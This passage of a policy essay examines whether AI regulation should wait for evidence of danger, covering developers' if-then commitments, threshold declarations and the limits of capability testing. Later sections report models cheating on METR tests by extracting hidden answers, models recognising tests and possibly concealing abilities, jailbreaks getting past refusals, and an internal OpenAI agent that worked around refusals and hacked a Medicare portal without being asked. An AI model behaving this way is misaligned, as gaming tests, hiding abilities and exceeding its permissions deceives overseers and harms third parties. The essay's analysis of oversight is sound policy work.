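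Nobody can yet measure what it costs to operate under the high-risk duties, because they have never applied. Companies have presumably spent money preparing for them, some of it for a deadline that later moved. The Commission plans to evaluate the act in 2029. Until someone collects cost figures, claims that early rules are ruinous or trivial remain largely guesses.

### Rules that cannot be undone

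The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) argued that the worst harm from an early rule might be permanent. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* was a reply to the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He reasoned that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, so a law demanding safe models would force developers to keep them behind restricted services. Only a few companies would then have full access to the most powerful models, which they would use to build better ones. In time those companies might become more powerful than the governments regulating them, and the effects of the law could be "impossible to undo", in which case t in the formula above would have no limit.

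This is a serious objection to licensing, which was Howard's main target. It is weaker against a law like SB 1047, which had no licences and required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. Nobody can recall published weights, which is also a reason not to wait. Howard supported some early rules, including disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and he thought governments could already regulate high-risk applications. The EU later had to postpone the part of the AI Act that covers those applications.

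### Rules that need less foresight

Toner and Fist asked which duties a government knew enough to impose in 2023. They thought it "premature to codify requirements" for testing models, since experts had not agreed on a set of tests, and they had similar doubts about licences and compulsory safety measures. But they called rules that improve what the government knows about frontier AI "shovel-ready". Developers could register their largest models and report the computation used, the test results and the precautions taken. Officials can ask which safeguards a company uses without knowing which are right. Once they have seen which tests work, they can make those compulsory.

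*Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, made the same point more bluntly. It argued that even if current safety tests were "no better than junk", that would count only against rules requiring particular safeguards. Governments would still have reason to require analysis and reports, because later rules will need that evidence. This is a good answer to Ball, who wanted to wait for a bill based on evidence, because companies hold much of the evidence and, without a legal duty, decide how much of it to release.

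Reporting has its own weaknesses. A developer that chooses its own tests can choose easy ones, so Toner and Fist wanted governments to build their own expertise. Publishing everything could expose trade secrets or help attackers. Legislators must still define who has to report, which brings back the problem of thresholds. But a mistake here does less harm than in a ban on release, because a harmless developer caught by the rule loses some staff time rather than a product.

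Some safeguards are also ready early. Toner and Fist thought that, of the stricter requirements, protection against model theft was closest to ready, because standards for secure software already existed. This fits Parson's finding about familiar risks in new technologies.

Legislators can also let an agency update definitions as knowledge improves. Parson recommended this for risks that must be regulated before they are well understood, provided the agency can loosen controls as well as tighten them. He accepted that it moves power from elected politicians to experts and makes accountability harder. Andreessen Horowitz objected both to outdated definitions and to an agency's discretion to revise them. Together, these objections would apply to almost any definition, however late a legislature wrote it, so they are not about timing.

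| Kind of rule | What legislators must know first | Force of premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards against new risks | Which precautions work | Strong |
| Required tests | Which tests reveal dangerous capabilities | Strong until experts agree on tests |
| Threshold fixed in statute | How computation will relate to ability for years ahead | Strong |
| Threshold an agency can revise | Roughly where to start | Moderate |
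| Security against theft | What already works for other software | Weak |
| Duty to write and follow a safety plan | Which subjects a plan should cover | Weak |
| Registration, reporting and whistleblower protection | What the government needs to find out | Very weak |

SB 1047 contained several of these kinds of rules. Premise 2 gives good reason to remove the bill's fixed dollar figure, and perhaps to soften its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, since that ban relied on immature tests. It gives little reason to reject the bill's duties to report incidents within 72 hours and to protect models against theft.

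## If-then commitments and what happened when thresholds were reached

Premise 5 of the argument is that if legislators wait until they know which rules to write, developers' promises have to protect the public in the meantime. Since 2025 the largest developers have had to act on those promises, because their models have reached some of the thresholds the developers set, or have come so close that no one can be sure whether they have. The same events test premise 1, that present models cannot cause a catastrophe.

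### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, and explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. These commitments are the conditional promises of premise 5, with the added promise that the developer will delay a model if its safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky thought this could appeal to people who disagree about how near the danger is. People who expect it soon can expect the commitments to require safeguards soon, while people who think it will never come can expect little expense beyond testing.

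Karnofsky's main example was a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise and fewer still want to use it, but a widely available model could give anyone access to it. He set the tripwire where a malicious person with a college education, but no relevant expertise, would have a substantial chance of success with the model's help. He suggested that "substantial" might mean more than 10%, and did not specify how much damage would count as catastrophic.

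The developer then needs a test. The ideal one would show whether novices could make and release a weapon with the model's help, but researchers can't run it. Volunteers can do comparable laboratory work with harmless materials, but such studies are slow and expensive, so most tests in 2024 just asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering these is easier than guiding someone through a real project, so a model that fails is probably not dangerous, but passing doesn't establish that a model is.

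Tests can also miss abilities that users bring out after release. To allow for this, Karnofsky proposed a safety buffer, in which the developer introduces the safeguards when tests suggest that the model is nearing the tripwire. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It relied on rough estimates instead.

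In the weapons example, Karnofsky required that even determined users reliably fail to get the dangerous advice from the model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. The first requirement is hard to meet because of "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. The second matters because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. To check for jailbreaks, a developer can hire a red team to attack the model as a criminal would, and accept the safeguards only if the team fails.

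A developer that could not provide these safeguards should not release the model, or even store it. In practice it would have to pause further development when warning signs appeared. But Karnofsky allowed for an escape clause that would let a developer stop complying if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building more capable models. Otherwise careful companies might fall behind careless ones. The drawback is that the clause weakens the promise most when competition is intense, which is also when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

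Karnofsky thought that, in the long run, governments should regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. He wrote in the Carnegie Endowment paper that voluntary commitments alone "are unlikely to keep risks low", since nobody should expect them to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also expected dangerous abilities to become cheaper to produce, which would bring in more developers and make it less likely that all of them followed the same practices.

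He did consider it "likely too early" to specify precautions by making companies follow particular if-then commitments, but he supported regulatory incentives for them to write their own. In his example timetable, voluntary commitments would spread first, followed by formal standards and outside audits. If these practices matured, governments could write rules based on tested commitments perhaps two years later, around September 2026. He also warned that if extremely dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not be good enough to contain them.

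### What the companies had promised

Three developers had published fairly detailed commitments when Karnofsky wrote. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded abilities as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or below after safeguards, and would develop it further only if it rated high or below. Google DeepMind had listed thresholds and possible safeguards but had not yet specified which safeguards each threshold would trigger, and would decide case by case.

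At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks in the same spirit before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each framework would define the thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could achieve that, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Taken literally, this promise was stricter than many binding rules, including SB 1047, which let a developer finish training a dangerous model as long as it took precautions and did not release it.

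Some of the sixteen companies did not keep even their promise to publish a framework. Early in 2026, Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, counted twelve companies with such frameworks, including Anthropic (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). On that count, at least four of the original sixteen had none. Premise 5 holds only if the first dangerous models come from companies that have made commitments, and the sixteen did include the leading American developers. But companies outside the group have promised nothing, and Karnofsky expected their number to grow as the technology got cheaper.

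### What developers did at the thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have issued the most important declarations so far. By their own accounts, they responded as follows.

| Date | Developer and threshold | Declaration | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons (ASL-3) | Had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards | Released the model with those safeguards |
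| July 2025 | OpenAI, biology (High) | Treated ChatGPT agent as High, as a precaution | Released it with stronger safeguards |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, cyber (High) | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution | Released it with cyber safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, AI research (AI R&D-4) | Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but this was getting harder to establish | Published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model |
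| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, cyber (Critical) | Could not rule it out for GPT-6 Astra | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, cyber (Critical) | Astra had reached it | Planned a release with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to selected users |

Anthropic began putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had still not determined whether that model needed them, but its policy required the higher standard whenever the company could not show that a model was well below a threshold. The safety buffer therefore worked much as Karnofsky had intended. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for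 dangerous content, and security against sophisticated thieves who do not work for a state. Anthropic (2026) later concluded that its policy had pushed it to build better classifiers, at a reasonable cost to the company.

This is good evidence that a voluntary commitment can change what a company does. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, gives the same example. Many departments had to cooperate to make the classifiers work, and he thinks they would not have without a publicly declared goal that leadership supported.

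But Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the month it first applied it. The earlier text did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders and described the revision as minor. The change may have been realistic, because it is very hard to protect model weights from skilled employees who are allowed to use them. A legislature can also weaken a duty before it applies, as the EU did with its high-risk rules, but it has to hold a public vote, while Anthropic needed only its own approval.

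OpenAI gave notice of its first High rating in June 2025, when it described how it was strengthening its safeguards and testing as its models approached the threshold for biology. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, as High for biology. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattack. The company has since released several more models and reports that it improved the cyber safeguards with each one.

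### The Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

The hardest test so far began on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. A model reaches this level if it can find flaws unknown to the makers of many well-protected, critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

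OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The new monitoring used about a fifth as much computation as the models it monitored.

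By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working break-in. It did something similar with an operating system. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and now judged the safeguards good enough to release it. At first only a small group of testers would be able to use its advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI would then extend access to more people working on defence.

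OpenAI appears to have kept an if-then commitment, including the promise to delay. But the two-week training pause began after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI cited both that incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so nobody can tell how long it would have paused for the threshold alone. The delay also lasted only a few weeks, which does not show that a company would give up a year's lead over its rivals.

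The safeguards are harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, a large improvement on the 59% refused by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past the model's own refusals, though classifiers and account monitoring, which this figure does not cover, may stop many of them. But Karnofsky's standard was that a determined user should *reliably* fail. OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests it cited and decided for itself that the remaining risk was low enough.

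The consequence of reaching Critical had also become less definite. Under the framework Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI would not develop a model further if it still rated critical after safeguards. By September 2026, OpenAI described Critical as a level that "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release". The two rules can lead to the same result, since the old one also took safeguards into account. But an outsider could tell from the old wording when development had to stop, whereas under the new wording OpenAI decides how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI has announced that it will revise the framework again.

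Other thresholds require little beyond what a developer is already doing. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of a known kind. When a model reaches CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards it has applied since 2025. It can therefore announce that a model has reached this threshold with almost no change to its practices. Under its old policy, announcing that a model had reached one of the highest levels could have meant stopping work.

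### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

From September 2023 Anthropic presented its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If it could not build the safeguards for the next level in time, it would pause. Williams and Freund point out that this promise always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless "bad actor" about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would lobby the American government to act.

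Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. By itself, Anthropic would at least keep its ASL-3 safeguards. Most of the stricter requirements, including security strong enough to stop most thefts by states, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic promised to work towards these, but did not promise to meet them regardless of what other companies did.

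It added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists what Anthropic plans to do in the coming months and years, which the company calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. An outside expert must review a report if it covers a model above a very high level of ability and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

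Anthropic retained a commitment to delay in two situations, both limited to models that could dramatically speed up AI research or do comparable work. If it had clear evidence that no rival would soon have such a model, it would hold its own back until it could make a strong case for safety or lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that every rival with such a model was taking adequate precautions, it would delay until it matched them. The commitment does not cover the situation most people worry about, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Nor does it cover cases where Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which any company can do without a policy.

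Some thresholds also changed, one of them as models approached it. On 10 February Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached AI R&D-4, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. For a model at that level, the old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic continued to publish its assessments of this kind of risk, so the public still got some of what the old duty would have provided.

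Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that test results had been more ambiguous than it expected, and that it could not meet the highest standards alone. It quoted the research organisation RAND, which had said that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would likely need government help.

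Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. It reported that this had largely not happened, that AI safety had gained little ground in Washington, and that progress there was not happening on its own "as AI becomes more capable or crosses certain thresholds". This matters because the argument for waiting depends on legislators acting once a developer discovers danger.

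### Why a developer might not declare a threshold

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also gave the company's own incentives as a justification. Declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. The public might then get a misleading picture of the risk. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described strong pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

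The incentive to delay is strongest when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic chose caution at ASL-3, where that meant adding some classifiers and doing some security work. But Karnofsky thought that meeting the security standard for the next levels could have required pausing for years. A company facing such a pause could, without lying, ask for a little more evidence before it accepts that a model is dangerous, and the tests are so ambiguous that it can nearly always find a reason to.

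An if-then commitment that requires a lot once a threshold is reached therefore gives the developer a reason to overlook reaching it. Requiring less makes it easier for the developer to be honest but gives the public less protection. Outside testers could help if they would lose nothing by reporting that a threshold had been reached. But Williams and Freund observed that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework" under its new policy, which still relies mostly on the company's own reports.

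They nonetheless came to view the change fairly positively. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had relied on the escape clause instead, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little to the risk. They noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard. But they thought it was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use its decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also argued that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

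### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Some reported that its employees had explicitly told them the policy bound the company, and argued that people had relied on this, for example when deciding where to work. They argued that a commitment a company can rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient was never a commitment. An earlier forum post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, had accused the company of changing an initial commitment around the release of Claude Opus 4.

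Karnofsky replied that he had always seen the first policy as an early version that would change, perhaps fundamentally. Anthropic had always been able to revise it, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. A long voluntary pause had never been a main goal. He wanted the policies to push companies to work faster on safeguards and to give legislators tested practices to draw on. He accepted that many people had understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also doubted that any frontier company would slow down much because of such a policy.

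His 2024 paper partly supports him, since he discussed escape clauses in it and expected that governments would have to step in. But he also defined an if-then commitment as including delay "if needed", and a reader could reasonably have taken Anthropic's version literally. Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

This disagreement makes little difference to premise 5, because a legislature could not have relied on Anthropic's promise to pause in either case. The critics say Anthropic abandoned the promise before any model had tested it, whereas Karnofsky says the company never firmly promised to pause while its rivals carried on. The evidence supports a narrower version of the premise: developers adopt safeguards that they can afford and know how to build, and may delay a model for some weeks to finish them. No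 developer is yet known to have accepted a long delay that would make it fall behind the leaders.

### Whether the danger still lies in the future

In September 2024 Karnofsky wrote that even the most powerful models were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and both sides of the fight over SB 1047 largely agreed. Whether premise 1 is still true depends on whether "dangerous" means that a developer has declared a dangerous capability, that a model has done harm, or that a catastrophe has happened.

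If a declared capability is enough, premise 1 is out of date for cyberattack. OpenAI rated its first model Critical about seven months after it first rated one High, and its definition of Critical refers to attacks on well-protected critical systems. SB 1047 listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among its critical harms. Ball wanted to wait for a clearer demonstration of catastrophic potential, and a model that can find unknown flaws in a protected browser and use them to break in comes close to one.

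One could reasonably object that an attacker would have to get past Astra's safeguards and would need a target whose failure could hurt large numbers of people, and that defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws first. OpenAI also did much of the testing itself, and it benefits commercially from a reputation for powerful models. But the company reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security measures, a large burden to accept just to make its models look powerful. The other objections concern how likely a catastrophe is, and they do not show that present models are too weak to contribute to one.

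The evidence on biological risk is less clear. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though it couldn't argue strongly that it was high either. In 2024 an opponent of early rules could cite the developers' own view that no model posed this danger, but by 2026 at least one leading developer would no longer say so.

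If "dangerous" means that a model has done harm, the break-in at Hugging Face met that definition on a small scale. It happened in July 2026, before OpenAI had declared any model Critical, and Astra was not involved. The harm fell far short of SB 1047's definition of critical harm, but a legislature relying on the highest threshold for its first warning would have learned of the danger from the break-in instead.

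No frontier model is known to have caused mass deaths or comparable damage. Someone who calls AI dangerous only after a catastrophe, as NetChoice's coalition came close to doing, can therefore still say the danger lies in the future. They could keep saying so until the first catastrophe, whatever models can do by then.

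## Whether dangerous capabilities can be detected in time

Premise 3 is that signs of danger will appear before any catastrophic harm. The break-in at Hugging Face was such a sign, but it was also a small harm. A sign helps only if someone notices it while the catastrophe can still be prevented, and how much time they have depends on how the catastrophe would come about.

Testers have to find a dangerous capability before wide release if members of the public would misuse the model, and before internal use begins if the model might do damage while its developer is still testing it. If thieves would misuse the model, testers have to find the capability before anyone copies the weights, which may be worth stealing even before training ends.

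Governments have mostly planned their tests around release. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), explains why that can be too late. A developer may find that a model is dangerous and rightly withhold it, but the model still exists inside the company, where someone could steal it or release it by accident. CFG concludes that governments should decide which systems are too risky to build at all. This proposal goes much further than SB 1047 did, and one can accept the point about timing without accepting the remedy.

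### Missed dangers and false alarms

A tester can miss a danger by clearing a model that could do serious harm, or raise a false alarm by treating a harmless model as dangerous. According to *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), missed dangers make people feel safe about unsafe systems, while false alarms lead governments to restrict safe ones for no reason. With a given set of tests, requiring stronger proof that a model is dangerous reduces false alarms but lets more dangers through.

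For many models, the evidence is too weak to show either that they are dangerous or that they are safe. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not show they were unnecessary. Ball wanted a clearer demonstration of catastrophic potential before legislators acted, so under his standard a model with inconclusive evidence would not prompt legislation. His standard accepts more missed dangers in return for fewer false alarms. That is reasonable if a false alarm means a burdensome statute and a missed danger means a modest loss, but it is harder to defend if the missed danger is a pandemic.

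Test results often prove less than people claim. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. Some developers have cited high scores as evidence of graduate-level reasoning, but Salaudeen and colleagues found that the scores mostly support the narrower claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

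Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, worked out mathematically how testers miss dangers. They place all dangers on a single scale and take the result of testing to be the highest level that any test detects. Since a model may be able to do more than the tests reveal, this result is a lower bound. Let y* be the threshold, y the model's true level and r(u) the sensitivity of the tests at level u. The chance of detecting that the model has crossed the threshold is then

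P(detection) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

If r is constant and the model has passed the threshold by a distance g, the chance of detection becomes 1 − exp(−r × g). At the moment of crossing, g is zero and so is the chance of detection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each generation of models adds one unit of danger and r is 1. Testers would then have a 63% chance of having detected the crossing one generation after it happened, and an 86% chance after two.

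By the same formula, a developer that adds a safety buffer by setting its alarm one unit below the real threshold has a 63% chance of a warning by the time a model becomes dangerous. But it will sometimes impose safeguards on models that have not reached the threshold. Bova and colleagues assume that a test never detects a danger that isn't there, and they admit that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to estimate. Still, in their simulations, both uncertainty about how fast abilities will grow and competition between developers delay detection.

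### Tests that understate ability

Testers can miss an ability because they did not give the model enough opportunity to show it. They usually limit how many tokens (the words or parts of words a language model reads and writes) it may use on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual limits with much higher ones. Most of the team work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

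The effect varied greatly by subject. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the average score on a set of expert-level mathematics problems by about 12 percentage points. Models gained about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. They gained almost nothing on medical questions and two programming benchmarks. But on 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that limit was too low to measure their full ability.

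McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually made better use of large allowances and solved harder tasks with them. A tester who keeps the same allowance will therefore tend to underestimate each new generation by more than the last. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold could do so by testing with a small allowance, even if it reports the result truthfully.

In the hacking exercises, the software reported whether an attempt had succeeded, which a real attacker can usually tell anyway. The objection that such feedback makes a test too easy is stronger for biology, where an amateur may not learn for weeks that a procedure has failed.

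Testers may also examine a weaker version of the model than the one people eventually use. Anthropic gave its partners a version of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026 that was much stronger than an early version. Epoch AI reported that some benchmark results came from the early version, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and that this led some people to think Mythos Preview was not notably better.

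After release, users can bring out abilities that testers never saw, as Anderljung and colleagues warned. According to CFG, removing a model's safety training can cost as little as $200. Testers can partly allow for this by testing a version without safeguards, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but they cannot try every tool that someone may later connect to the model.

### Biology and the zone of ambiguity

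In biology, testers have the opposite problem, because models now do too well on the easy tests. Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was either low or high, and it calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

Anthropic applied safeguards as a precaution because of this uncertainty, but found that it made a weak case for asking other developers and governments to act. Uncertainty can be enough for a developer to choose caution, but legislators who have been told to wait for evidence will take it as a reason to keep waiting.

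Better evidence has to come from laboratory work, which is slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use frontier models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so the models could help freely.

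The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Of those with models, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference of one person that could easily be chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A warning, based on exam scores, that these models could turn novices into virologists would have been false, or at least premature.

But the trial does not rule out a substantial effect either. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For 21 of the 22 recorded steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher with models than without. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that models made success on a typical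 task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

The results were also old when they appeared. Participants started on 26 June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 in August, two weeks before the trial ended. By the time the paper came out on 18 February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic likewise complains that more powerful models are available by the time laboratory studies finish.

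This delay matters more when a study finds that a model gives little help, because a stronger model may give more. If the trial had found that the models of mid-2025 helped novices a great deal, legislators could reasonably have assumed that later models would too. Slow studies can therefore confirm a danger late, but they can seldom show that the newest model is safe.

### When the measuring instruments run out

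Researchers measure a model's ability to work alone by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current task set has too few long tasks.

The following month METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR (2026) reported that the test result depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating attempts.

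| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities, that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well have been right, but opponents of waiting worry most about a sudden leap, which is hard to predict from past trends.

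AISI is running into the same limit. The longest task in its main set of short hacking tests would take an expert 12 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a fairly low token cap. Without that cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

A test that every model passes still gives some warning, because it shows that ability is high. But it does not measure how high, so it cannot distinguish a model just past one threshold from one that has reached the next.

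### Models that recognise tests

A model may also recognise a test and could then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but did not report how often this occurred. Recognising a test does not prove that a model changed its behaviour in response, and nothing METR reported shows that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed an ability.

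METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and hiding its misconduct, the company would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought that ordinary testing before release could not show whether a model with clean results was safe or just good at appearing safe, and that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to find out.

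That access is hard to get. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. METR did not change its conclusions, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The Medicare portal

Even real break-ins can go unnoticed for months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files.

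Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explains that OpenAI found the break-in only because the Hugging Face attack in July led it to review past activity by its models. That review covered billions of test and training runs, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Officials first read the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email was sent.

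| Stage | Time after the break-in |
|---|---|
| OpenAI has recorded the incident | Nearly 8 weeks |
| OpenAI emails the government | Nearly 12 weeks |
| Officials confirm the weakness | More than 12 weeks |
| The prime minister tells the public | About 14 weeks |

The government had not noticed the intrusion either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also examine why official systems had missed the breach.

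The damage was slight. The portal held aggregate statistics, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Defence Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". But the agent had worked around refusals without anyone asking it to hack anything. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Cyprus Mail that the incident seemed a significant escalation from similar ones. The two assessments are compatible, because Marles was describing what the agent took and Chiodo was describing how seriously it had misbehaved.

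Testing before release would not have prevented this, since the agent was already at work inside the company. OpenAI evidently had the records it needed to reconstruct the break-in, but it did not review them until another incident gave it a reason to. The monitoring it introduced in August should shorten such delays. The case is still a problem for premise 3, because when OpenAI issued its warning about Astra on 7 August, one of its agents had hacked a government website seven weeks earlier and the government concerned had heard nothing about it.

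### Where the warning came early

The best evidence for premise 3 also comes from cyberattacks. AISI built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish them. Because AISI counts how many steps a model completes, it can see models getting closer to a complete attack before any model succeeds.

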